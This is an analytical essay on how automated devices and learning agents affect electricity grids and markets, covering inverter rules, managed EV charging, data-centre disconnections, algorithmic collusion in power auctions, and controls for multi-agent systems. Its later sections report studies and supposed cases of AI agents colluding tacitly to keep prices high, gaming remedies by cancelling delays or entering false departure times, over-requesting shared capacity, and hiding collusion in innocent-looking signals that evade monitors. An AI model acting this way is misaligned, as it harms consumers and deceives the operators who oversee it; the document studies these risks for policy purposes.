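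Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) calls charging passively managed when owners schedule it around a utility's prices, and actively managed when a load controller's algorithm schedules it, though the owner can override the algorithm. Intelligent Octopus Go and Charge Anytime in the UK and Jedlix in the Netherlands and France use active management. Owners get free or discounted electricity in return.

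*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that 45 percent of US residential customers in 2023 lived where a utility offered a time-of-use tariff, which is cheaper at set hours. In those areas, 14 percent of customers had a tariff that varied over time, up from 3 percent in 2015. These customers made up about 6 percent of all US residential customers. Companies had also launched 110 managed charging programmes since 2013. These figures count customers and programmes, so they do not show how much power software controls.

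Data centres are much larger. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 gigawatts by 2030. Backup systems can disconnect these sites from the grid within moments, without anyone deciding to do so at the time.

### Solar inverters and the 50.2 Hz rule

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use. From 2005 or 2006, Germany required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, as Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains. The rule was harmless while solar power was negligible, but by 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70 percent of it on the low-voltage network.

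Ecofys calculated that solar systems with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts could shut down abruptly on a sunny day. Europe's shared reserve could cover the loss of only 3 gigawatts, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. Suppose a surplus of 2 gigawatts had pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz. Switching off 2 gigawatts of solar power would have solved the problem, but switching off all 9 would have left a shortage of 7 gigawatts, more than twice what the reserve could cover.

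In July 2012 a new ordinance gave Germany three years to retrofit the affected systems. Network operators had to organise and finance the work, and owners had to cooperate. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, had put the number of systems at about 315,000, a count that excluded rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts or less.

FNN listed several possible changes. Some inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Others could still switch off abruptly, but at frequencies that differed between types of inverter. If nine equal groups had switched off at nine different frequencies, for example, each step would have removed only 1 gigawatt, and no more groups would have switched off once the surplus was gone.

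pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations* (2014) reported that the retrofits had reached about half of some 400,000 affected systems by August 2014. According to pv Europe, they have since reached every system above 10 kilowatts installed before 2012. Clean Energy Wire notes that gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018.

Germany had a similar problem at 49.5 hertz, the frequency at which wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would have switched off. Even one plant switching off would have made the shortage worse, because a low frequency means that the grid is already short of power. In December 2014 the government approved a rule requiring the operators of about 21,000 facilities to change their settings.

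Both problems were coordination failures rather than social dilemmas. Owners of solar panels gained nothing from disconnecting at exactly 50.2 hertz, so they had no reason to undo the retrofit. Engineers could also estimate the danger before it caused a blackout, because they knew the rule and roughly how many inverters followed it.

### Car chargers and the start of the cheap hours

Car owners can lower their bills by following the same signal. To measure the effect on local networks, Bailey and colleagues randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, to three groups. Owners of 70 cars received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. or from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Owners of another 70 received the same reward for charging at home at any hour, but let an app schedule the charging so that each car would be ready by the departure time its owner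 had entered. Owners of the other 62 continued charging as before.

Electric cars were too rare in the area for many to share a transformer, the device that connects a group of homes to the network. The researchers therefore put the cars into groups of ten and compared each group's demand, plus typical household use, with the capacity of an imaginary transformer. Cheap hours moved charging out of the evening but more than doubled overloads, because so many cars charged together at night. When the app controlled charging, evening overloads fell without a matching increase at night.

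Such overloads would not necessarily cause power cuts. Transformers can briefly carry up to twice their rated load, though frequent overloading wears them out. The researchers deliberately gave many of the imaginary transformers a low capacity, so the experiment is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often real transformers would overload.

Bailey and colleagues explain the effect with a formula that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964. The capacity a transformer needs is

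q = Σ (average demandᵢ + λ Kᵢ σᵢ),

where σᵢ measures how much household i's demand varies, λ is a safety factor and Kᵢ is the correlation between that household's variation and the whole group's. If ten identical households vary independently, K is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and together they need 3.2 times the margin of one household. If a tariff makes them all vary in step, K is 1 and they need ten times the margin. The tariff can therefore roughly triple the spare capacity a street needs without anyone using more electricity.

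*The overlooked price feedback* describes how Samende and colleagues combined charging records from 96 British households with simulated local networks. Electricity was cheapest from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. Once about 20 percent of households had an electric car, a new peak in demand formed around 1 a.m. Above 30 percent, it exceeded the evening peak, and in the urban network it reached as much as four times the evening peak.

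Hirth argues that most studies exaggerate the problem for tariffs that follow the hourly wholesale price, because 34 of 38 simulation studies ignored the effect of charging on that price. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged and discharged in response to prices. After adjusting for the cars' extra electricity use, the local peak rose by 260 percent when the price was fixed in advance, but by only 5 percent when it responded to demand.

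However, the new peaks returned where electric cars were much more common than in the country as a whole, because a national price barely reflects demand on one street. The model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how cars will respond, and Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that they currently do not. A tariff with fixed cheap hours has no such feedback, because the price at 11:30 p.m. stays the same however many cars start charging.

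### Britain's random delay

The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points sold for private use in Great Britain to wait for a random time before they start charging or change their charging rate. By default, the delay is up to 10 minutes, and the charge point draws a new one each time. It must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

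The regulations require most charge points to come with pre-set charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change or remove these hours, but if many keep the same setting, their cars will be ready to start charging together. The random delay then spreads out the starts. Owners can cancel the delay each time it occurs, and it does not apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent delay or while the charger is providing certain demand response services.

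If a million 7-kilowatt chargers started at the same moment, they would add 7 gigawatts of demand. If delays spread their start times evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by 0.7 gigawatts a minute, which would give power stations time to respond.

The delay helps a local transformer much less. Cars in the Alberta experiment took about 23 kilowatt-hours a day, which is more than three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If all the cars on a street start within ten minutes of one another, they are soon all charging at once, and the peak is as high as it would be without the delay.

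Even a much longer random delay could fail to lower the peak. Suppose each car needs three hours of charging within the cheap period from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. Each must start by 2:30 a.m., so every car is charging at that moment, whatever its random delay. If half the cars charged before 2:30 and half after, the peak would be half as high, but someone would have to assign the shifts.

### Data centres that count voltage dips

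At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's safety equipment cut the power, then automatically tried to restore it three times from each end. This often works because many faults are brief, but this one was permanent. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

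About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, then left the grid. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected them. Many data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid when it ends. At some, the equipment also counts dips and typically switches to backup power after three within a minute. These data centres then stay on backup until staff reconnect them.

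The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off at that point and did not return for hours. Trying to restore a line and protecting servers from an unstable supply are both sensible, but together the two rules turned a fault on one line into a large loss of demand.

The grid coped well. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7 percent above normal before operators brought it down. NERC found that neither had reached a dangerous level, so the Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* is more alarming than this evidence supports. But NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

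On 22 July 2026 a similar event removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand, the largest such loss in PJM's history. Another line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. Their switch reduced the flow of power and raised the voltage, which was the signal for data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid about a minute later. According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes.

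In May 2026 NERC issued an alert that required grid companies to take seven actions. But its reliability standards did not apply to data centres at the time of the July event. Six days before the event, FERC, the federal energy regulator, had ordered NERC to submit its first reliability standards for data centres by the end of the year.

Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Wharton expected this first set to deal with connection requirements and technical data, and expected NERC to follow in 2027 with minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance.

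PJM has not waited for those, and in November 2026 it asked FERC to approve its own requirements for large computing sites to stay connected through brief changes in voltage and frequency. They would take effect in January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. Unlike the owners of German solar systems, data-centre owners may have a reason to resist, because disconnecting early protects their own equipment while everybody else bears the effect on voltage and frequency.

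### What each remedy costs the owner

Four remedies are available for charging peaks, and they differ in what they prevent and what they ask of owners.

| Remedy | Effect on demand | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Turns a sudden jump into a gradual rise | A wait of a few minutes |
| Staggered cheap hours | Splits one peak into several smaller ones | A shorter or less convenient cheap period |
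| Direct control by a company | Can fit charging to local capacity | Less say over when the car charges |
| Limit set by the network operator | Caps demand whatever the price | Slower charging while the limit applies |

A random delay of up to ten minutes averages five minutes, during which a 7-kilowatt charger would have supplied about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. The owner loses money only if the car then has to finish charging after the cheap period ends. If electricity costs 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour by then, the owner pays about 12 cents extra. The delay is therefore a very good remedy for sudden jumps in national demand, but a weak one for streets where many cars charge at once.

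Staggered tariffs could give half a street cheap electricity from 11:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. and the other half from 2:30 to 5:30 a.m. A car that needs 23 kilowatt-hours would get 21 of them at the low price. The halves would have to be balanced on each transformer, and neighbours would pay different prices at the same time, which some might consider unfair.

Direct control did best in Alberta, and active users overrode it less than 1 percent of the time, although doing so cost them only that day's reward. But 20 of the 70 cars under direct control left the experiment early, compared with 9 of the 70 with cheap hours and 3 of the 62 in the control group. Bailey and colleagues think software problems were an important reason, but cannot rule out dissatisfaction. Direct control also makes many cars depend on one company, whose mistakes could affect them all at once, which is one reason to consider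 licensing load controllers.

The network operator can limit charging power without knowing when anyone plans to leave. If it cut a charger from 7 kilowatts to 4, a 23-kilowatt-hour charge would take almost six hours instead of a little over three. Most owners would not notice overnight, but someone leaving at 3 a.m. might. Hirth suggests limits or network charges based on congestion may be necessary where electric cars cluster.

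A trial in Utrecht combined some of these methods. The company running public charging stations scheduled charging by wholesale prices plus a network charge based on the local transformer's load. It also capped charging at the lower rates to prevent a new peak. According to *The overlooked price feedback*, transformers were congested about a fifth less often than with uncontrolled charging.

### Agents that can adapt to the remedy

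The same arithmetic applies to learning agents. Ten cars that charge at the same time need the same transformer capacity whether they follow a timer or a policy that their manufacturer trained once and installed in all of them. Learning agents could also cause something like the second wave of disconnections in Virginia, if one group's response changes a price or voltage that another group reacts to.

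Learning agents would be harder to assess in advance than devices with fixed rules. Ecofys could estimate the 9 gigawatts at risk because the inverters had a known threshold. A learned policy may contain no explicit threshold, so engineers would have to look for one in the agents' behaviour by testing many of them together under conditions that rarely occur. Even fixed rules can go unnoticed. NERC found out about the dip-counting scheme only by talking to data-centre owners after the event.

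Agents might also learn to get around a remedy. A simple charger applies the random delay every night unless its owner cancels it. An agent with the owner's permissions and a reward for lower bills might cancel it whenever that saved a few cents. Under direct control, an agent could enter a false early departure time so that its car charged first. If many agents did this, the company could no longer tell which cars needed to charge first. None of the three cases shows whether agents would behave like this, because the devices involved could not learn.

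An agent could also respond to high prices at 1 a.m. by charging its car at 3 a.m. instead, which would help only if the price reflected conditions on its own street. Companies could correct agents with a software update, while Germany's inverters took years to correct. However, a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

A limit enforced by the network connection would be harder for an agent to evade than a random delay it can cancel. Regulators could also require that only a person pressing a button on the charger can cancel the delay. An owner who needed the car urgently could then still start charging at once, but software could not skip the delay every night.

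## Bidding agents in electricity markets

A power station or a large battery can help set the wholesale price of electricity, while a household's charger has almost no influence on it. If the agents that bid on behalf of power stations and large batteries cooperate, everyone who buys electricity may pay more.

### How generators and batteries bid

In Australia's National Electricity Market, each plant offers power in up to ten price bands, such as 50 megawatts at $40 per megawatt-hour and another 30 megawatts at $90. Bidders fix the prices a day ahead but can change the quantity in each band until just before the auction. Every five minutes, an auction accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand and pays all accepted sellers the same price, set by the most expensive offer accepted.

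A staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, explains why this encourages sellers to bid their true costs. A power station that costs $20 to run can bid $20 and still receive $60 if that is the market price. If it bids $70, it sells nothing and misses out on a $40 profit. But the design works only if sellers cannot predict one another's offers or decide on them together.

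A battery holds a limited amount of energy, so selling now leaves less to sell later. An owner who expects a price of $300 at 7 p.m. may reasonably bid $300 at 5 p.m., even if charging cost only $30. This makes it hard to tell whether an owner bids high to save energy for a more valuable hour or to keep the price up.

### Tacit collusion

Suppose two power stations can each supply all 100 megawatts a town needs, at a cost of $20 per megawatt-hour. Each can bid only $60 or $80. The lower bidder supplies the town, and equal bidders split the sale. The table shows their hourly profits, with station A's first.

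| | B bids $60 | B bids $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids $60** | $2,000, $2,000 | $4,000, $0 |
| **A bids $80** | $0, $4,000 | $3,000, $3,000 |

The stations face the same dilemma as the two skippers, because bidding $60 earns more in any single auction. But suppose they meet every hour and each responds to an undercut by bidding $60 from then on. Undercutting then gains a station $1,000 once and loses it $1,000 in every later hour, so both can keep bidding $80 if their discount factor is above 0.5. At that price, the town pays $8,000 an hour instead of $6,000.

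Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers coordinate to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In the classic form, the threat of punishment stops sellers from undercutting one another.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. If a weak power line limits station B to 30 megawatts, the town needs at least 70 from station A. Station A can then earn $4,200 by bidding $80, whatever B does, more than it could earn by bidding $60. This market power lets A raise the price without B's cooperation.

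In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simulated pricing agents using Q-learning could learn to collude by trial and error. Without being told to collude or communicating with each other, the agents charged more than the competitive price and punished rivals that undercut them. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that such agents can collude even when they cannot observe each other's choices directly. Low prices set off price wars, which were harshest at the start and then faded. Drops in demand could also set them off.

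Sara Fish and colleagues later found that language-model agents could also reach high prices without instructions to collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played both buyers and sellers, and the sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but mixing different models did not always reduce it, and pressure to make more profit led agents to collude sooner and more. The auctions were for a generic good, so they did not include the limited storage or congested lines that affect electricity prices.

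### Batteries and poor exploration

*Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2020) simulated a few Q-learning agents trading a storable good, using battery operation as its example. The agents saw only past prices and their own payoffs, yet quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of the work, each agent operated batteries for many households and tried to maximise those households' benefit. Agents that each try to benefit their own customers can therefore make consumers as a whole worse off.

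Abada and Lambin found that such results could come from poor exploration, where an agent stops trying alternatives too soon. A Q-learning agent usually picks the bid with the highest estimated profit but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Designers often reduce exploration as training proceeds.

In the example of the two stations, suppose both agents happened to change their bids at the same time early in training. Each has learned that $60 earns $2,000 and $80 earns $3,000, so both bid $80. If one agent bid $60 while the other stayed at $80, it would earn $4,000. But if each new result moves its estimate for $60 only a tenth of the way towards $4,000, it needs seven such bids before that estimate exceeds the one for $80.

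An agent that explores in 10 percent of auctions, choosing either bid with equal probability, would make these seven tries in about 140 auctions. At 0.1 percent, it would need about 14,000 auctions, which would take about seven weeks with an auction every five minutes. If exploration ends before then, the price stays at $80 even though neither agent would punish an undercut.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, studied this mechanism in a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that had no memory and so could not punish each other. The agents could get stuck cooperating if exploration faded too quickly, but they did not end up cooperating when exploration stayed constant and time was unlimited. In a simulated market, agents that explored more cooperated less.

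Apparent collusion disappeared when Abada and colleagues used more sophisticated learning algorithms. One of these also consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed. The researchers therefore suggest that a company's choice of an overly simple algorithm may itself be a sign of collusion.

Abada and Lambin tried several remedies. Adding a player that aimed to maximise social welfare, such as a regulator, hardly helped. Giving each small generator its own independent algorithm made the market more competitive, as did having a regulated participant trade while the algorithms were learning, to teach them not to collude. They acknowledge that these remedies may be hard to implement.

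*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) identifies correlated learning as a main cause of collusion and suggests telling agents what they would have earned from other choices. In the example, an agent with this information would learn that bidding $60 against a rival's $80 earns $4,000 without trying that bid. This addresses mistakes, but a patient agent could still decide not to undercut its rival if it expects punishment.

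### Punishment or market power

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether four learning generators punished one another. The study simulated 18 markets that varied in demand, in how much the generators' running costs differed, and in the limits on power lines. Prices were generally modestly above the competitive level when the lines had ample capacity, and much higher when congestion could occur. In the congested markets, mark-ups were larger when demand was higher and the generators' costs were more similar.

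The researchers then chose three congested markets that looked suspicious and forced one generator in each to compete aggressively. In two of them, rivals lowered their bids, cutting that generator's profit, and later raised them again. In one of these two, a rival free-rode by leaving nearly all of the punishment to the others. In the third market, rivals did not respond this way, and the high prices probably came from market power, as with station A and the weak line.

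Removing most of the agents' memory and patience ended the apparent punishment but did not consistently lower their bids. Congestion therefore seems to explain part of the high prices, even in the two markets with signs of collusion.

This test does not clearly separate punishment from ordinary competition. A generator that loses sales to a cheaper rival may lower its bid to win them back rather than to punish the rival, and an agent with almost no memory cannot respond for either reason. Removing the agents' patience but keeping their memory would have been more informative, because a generator that gives up profit to punish a rival benefits only later.

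The result also complicates Abada and colleagues' finding that more sophisticated algorithms compete. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used an advanced method in which one neural network chooses bids and others evaluate them, but during training the evaluating networks could use joint market information that competing companies would not normally share. The researchers describe their results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

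### Evidence from Australian batteries

The most direct evidence from a real electricity market concerns shared bidding software. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied 52 large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used public documents to identify the bidding software of 42. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the combined capacity of those 42 batteries.

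Batteries that used the same software tended to change their bids at the same time. From July 2025, the average correlation in timing was 0.35 for batteries in the same region with the same software provider, and 0.04 for those with different providers. This doesn't prove collusion, because software that uses the same forecasts can produce similar bids even if it serves each owner separately.

Eschenbaum therefore tested whether owners passed up profitable sales that would have hurt other users of the same software. For each battery, the study estimated the future value of the stored energy, lowered some of the battery's high-priced offers to around the market price and recalculated the auction results.

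Suppose a battery could sell 10 megawatts for an hour, which would lower the price from $200 to $198 per megawatt-hour. If the energy would be worth $150 per megawatt-hour later, the battery's owner gains $480 by selling now. But if rival owners' batteries with the same software are selling 300 megawatts in that hour, the lower price reduces their revenue by $600. An agent that serves only its owner makes the sale, while one that maximises the combined profit of the software's users does not.

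The test estimates how much weight the bids give to those rivals' profits, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the owner's own). The estimate was mostly close to 1 when one provider's software controlled about 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. The test found no sign of this behaviour below 30 percent, and there were too few cases with several owners to test for it reliably above 70 percent.

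Eschenbaum also tested 500 groups of similar size, made up of batteries that used other software, in place of the batteries that shared software. None explained the bids as well. The pattern was strongest in bids submitted less than 15 minutes before the auction, when forecasts are most accurate, so hindsight is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence is weaker for Fluence at shares of 30 to 40 percent. An unobserved cost of $8 per megawatt-hour could explain the restraint there, and Eschenbaum's estimates of the value of stored energy vary by up to about $11 depending on how they are calculated. The study also infers behaviour from bids without examining the software, so it cannot show whether anyone designed the software to protect other clients' profits.

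Eschenbaum estimates that the restraint costs consumers about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year. In the affected auctions, the median price increase was $1.28 per megawatt-hour. This is a small cost for a market that supplies most Australians, but the estimate covers only one battery changing its bids at a time, and the battery fleet is growing quickly.

Agents can produce this result without learning to punish one another. It fits Shaki and colleagues' model of a provider that advises several players and maximises their combined payoff. In a market where all those players are sellers, they can gain while buyers lose.

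### Whether simulated collusion would survive in real markets

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel object that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a company. The experiments also typically have competitors commit to the same algorithm and start using it at the same time. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents trained for 100,000 auctions, or almost a year at one every five minutes, while demand and costs stayed fixed. Companies could train agents faster in a simulator, but the agents would then need to cope with real rivals that behave differently.

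In a submission to the Australian government seven months before Eschenbaum's study, Fluence (2026), the company behind Mosaic, rejected concerns about collusion. It said that its software differs from the reinforcement learning in the simulations because it uses machine learning to forecast prices, then calculates bids within limits the customer sets. It also said that human traders are on duty around the clock and often override the software. Eschenbaum argues that the complexity and speed of bidding make overrides unlikely. Records of how often traders changed the software's bids in the affected auctions would help settle the disagreement.

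Fluence also argued that the market is becoming more competitive, and expected newcomers to control around 40 percent of a 10.5-gigawatt battery fleet by the end of 2027. The Australian Energy Regulator later found that renewables and batteries had eased pressure on the wholesale market in 2025 (reported in Heynes, 2026, *One market into many*). In *Significant shift*, Vorrath (2026) also linked more batteries and more diverse ownership of wind and solar to lower prices and stronger competition.

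A market with many battery owners can still be concentrated if they rely on a few providers of bidding software. Eschenbaum found that battery capacity in Queensland and Victoria was more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner. New owners increase competition less if they all buy the same bidding software. Batteries can lower prices overall even if shared software reduces competition between them.

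The AEMC considers the market vulnerable for other reasons too. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80 percent of its electricity in 2023, and congested lines can temporarily leave a region with even fewer competitors. Bidders compete every five minutes and have a lot of information about one another, while most customers barely respond to wholesale prices.

Regulators watch bids, but proving collusion from them is hard, especially when changing forecasts give bidders a legitimate reason to revise their offers. *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* (Chan, 2021) argued that Australian law at the time did not prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market. Regulators can act on simpler failures. Western Australia's regulator fined the state-owned company Synergy 1.2 million Australian dollars over a battery software error that inflated wholesale prices, according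 to *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error* (Heynes, 2026).

Evidence also comes from markets other than electricity. In a 2020 working paper cited by the AEMC, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations' margins rose by 9 percent on average after they adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29 percent where two stations shared a postcode. Eschenbaum cites research by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, who found that shared pricing software for rental housing took competitors' profits into account. Together with the Australian bids, these studies make it hard to dismiss the concern as a product of simulations. They support the concern most strongly in markets with few sellers or shared software, and are weaker evidence on whether independent agents would learn to punish one another in a large power market.

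### Helping neighbours without helping cartels

Several features that help household agents share a cable can also help sellers keep prices high. One is patience, because turn-taking between households and high bids by the two power stations last only if the agents care enough about future savings or profits. Raising an agent's discount factor can make both easier to sustain.

Rewarding agents for helping others creates a similar problem. Perera and colleagues give a household's agent a bonus when it accepts a cost that lowers prices for other households. If a bidding agent instead received a bonus for giving up sales when this raised other sellers' profits, it would learn to hold back supply.

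The effect depends on who counts as part of the group. In the battery example, selling another 10 megawatts reduces the other users' profits by $600 but saves buyers $2 on every megawatt-hour. An agent that gave equal weight to buyers and all sellers would make the sale, because it uses energy worth $150 to replace power that would have cost about $200. The lower price only moves money between buyers and sellers. But sellers have little reason to give their agents this goal.

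Home batteries make the conflict harder to avoid because they both buy and sell. Renew Economy reports that the AEMC sees them as a check on collusion, since many small batteries can start supplying power when prices rise. But they are a weaker check if one company controls most of them. The same software that staggers charging to protect a street's transformer could hold back evening sales to keep prices high.

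Separate learning algorithms made Abada and Lambin's battery market more competitive, but they did poorly at keeping a district's demand steady in Mohammadi and colleagues' simulations. A company could coordinate charging on each street but prepare each owner's wholesale bids without using other clients' bids or profits. That would remove the most direct way to maximise clients' combined profit, but using the same forecasts for every client could still make their bids rise and fall together.

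Publishing more market data may help batteries bid more efficiently, but it may also make their bids more synchronised. In July 2025, Australia's market operator began releasing more data on how much energy batteries had stored. Eschenbaum found that before the change, shifting energy offers between price bands would have raised a battery's profit by more than $1 in 21.7 percent of sampled cases. Afterwards, the figure was 8.8 percent, which suggests that batteries were using their energy more efficiently. But bids from batteries with the same software also became more synchronised. The AEMC recommends publishing only what bidders need to bid efficiently, and avoiding data that would help them predict a competitor's prices or how much energy it can store or generate.

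## Controls for populations of agents from different organisations

Australia's market operator can decide what information bidders receive, but each company decides how its own bidding software works. The operator of a street's cable or a bank of chargers is in much the same position. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out controls for such situations. Its framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes between settings where one organisation runs every agent, settings where several organisations deploy agents under common rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Electricity networks mostly fall into the second group, which the framework calls federated governance, because everyone who connects accepts the operator's conditions.

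The framework collects possible controls from other research but does not test them. It focuses on language-model agents run by organisations, so it fits a company that controls thousands of home chargers better than a household that installs its own agent.

### Restraint that others can exploit

Reid and colleagues begin with a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid requests to an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few requests. Reid and colleagues expect the same problem among energy-trading or grid-management agents that draw on water in a reservoir or capacity on a transmission line.

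Reid and colleagues argue that the shared system has to enforce limits on use, because if one company builds restraint into its agents, other companies' agents will take more. Suppose a reservoir refills by 50 units a month and five companies take 10 each. If one company starts taking 20, the other four can let the reservoir shrink or cut their own use to 7.5 each. If they cut, the company that took more benefits, and each of the others has a reason to copy it.

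This argument is strongest against unconditional restraint. An agent that holds back only while others do can protect its owner from exploitation, but when hundreds of users share a resource, it does so by helping to deplete it. The fishers Ostrom studied limited themselves, but they could watch one another and punish offenders. Reid and colleagues cite the same work in support of monitoring, quotas and graduated sanctions.

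### Quotas

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions alone could stop agents from asking for too much. Five language-model agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total exceeded 20, the server multiplied each request by (20 ÷ total)². Five requests of 4 gave each agent 4, while five requests of 8 gave each agent 2.

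Under this rule, an agent always gets the most by requesting 8. If the other four request 4 each, an agent that requests 8 receives 5.6 instead of 4, and the others drop to 2.8 each. Some agents were instructed to put their own task first, some to put avoiding overload first, and some were given both goals without a ranking. Overload was less severe under the last two instructions, but none of the three eliminated it. Some agents never lowered their requests, even though they received a report on allocations after every round.

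The server's penalty could not deter over-requesting because it fell on everybody. If the server had given no agent more than 4 whenever it was full, an agent asking for 8 would have gained nothing and harmed nobody. Whoever physically controls the resource has to run such a quota. Equal quotas waste capacity when some users need less than their share, but quotas based on need give agents a reason to exaggerate. Prices partly avoid both problems, though they favour agents whose owners can pay more.

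Agents can also exploit the rules for allocating a resource. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents queued for a processor with 20 cheap hours available. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When these promotions were free, agents A and C tended to promote each other until they had used all 20 hours, and B could not finish its job.

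Huang and colleagues treat this as a harmful monopoly, but by the experiment's figures, the ordinary queue would have been worse. Three first stages would have left only two cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the higher price. There was only enough cheap time for two jobs, so at least one agent had to go without, and the queue's designer had left the agents to decide which.

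### Identity

A quota per agent achieves little if one owner can register ten agents. Computer scientists call using multiple identities to get around such a limit a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

An electricity network can avoid much of this problem by attaching the quota to a meter, because a household that registers a second agent still has only one meter. Public chargers that take bookings by account are more exposed. Their operators would need a shared registry, trusted by all of them, that links each agent to a verified person or company.

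Reid and colleagues also want each organisation to sign a record of what its agents did, so that investigators can combine the records after a failure. A signature commits the organisation to its account but does not prove that the account is true. Knowing each agent's identity also does not settle who is at fault when ten chargers together overload a transformer, because every charger contributed and none was decisive.

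### Monitoring total demand

A company can watch its own agents closely and still miss an overload they are helping to cause. A meter on the transformer detects the overload without revealing what any one household is doing, so the network operator is the natural party to run this control.

Reid and colleagues propose linking such measurements to circuit breakers, automatic responses modelled on those of stock exchanges. As total use passes successive thresholds, the system slows requests, then reduces allocations and finally pauses everything. Reid and colleagues want the thresholds kept secret so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy is hard to defend for electricity, because honest agents cannot plan to stay within a limit they don't know, and a learning agent could discover it by trial and error.

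A circuit breaker can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. If it cuts every charger at the same threshold and later releases them all at once, it repeats the mistake of Germany's 50.2-hertz rule. The breaker needs to reduce and restore demand gradually.

Compulsory delays need similar care. Reid and colleagues suggest them for markets such as energy retail, and describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier, push up its price and then all move to the next. A delay between an agent's decision and the switch gives people time to respond. But if all the agents wait equally long, they still move together, so the delays should differ, as they do for British charge points.

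Total demand is a poor indicator of collusion. Citing a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion: agents may discuss it openly, reach it by observing one another's actions, or conceal it in innocent-looking signals. Reading agents' messages works best for detecting the first kind. To detect the other two, a market operator has to look for bids that move together, though shared forecasts can also cause this.

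### Graduated sanctions

Penalties matter where a breach is detected only after it happens, such as when a household has already drawn more than its share from a community battery. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models Ostrom's graduated sanctions with a counter for each player. Every breach raises the player's later penalties, but the counter can fall over time so that early mistakes eventually stop adding to them.

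Penalties that rise with each recorded breach deter repeated breaches only if the system erases old ones slowly enough. Suppose exceeding the limit saves an owner 50 cents, and the penalty is 20 cents for each breach already on record. The first three breaches incur penalties of 0, 20 and 40 cents, so they are still profitable, but the fourth incurs 60 cents and is not. If the system erases one breach a month, however, an agent can exceed the limit once a month indefinitely without penalty.

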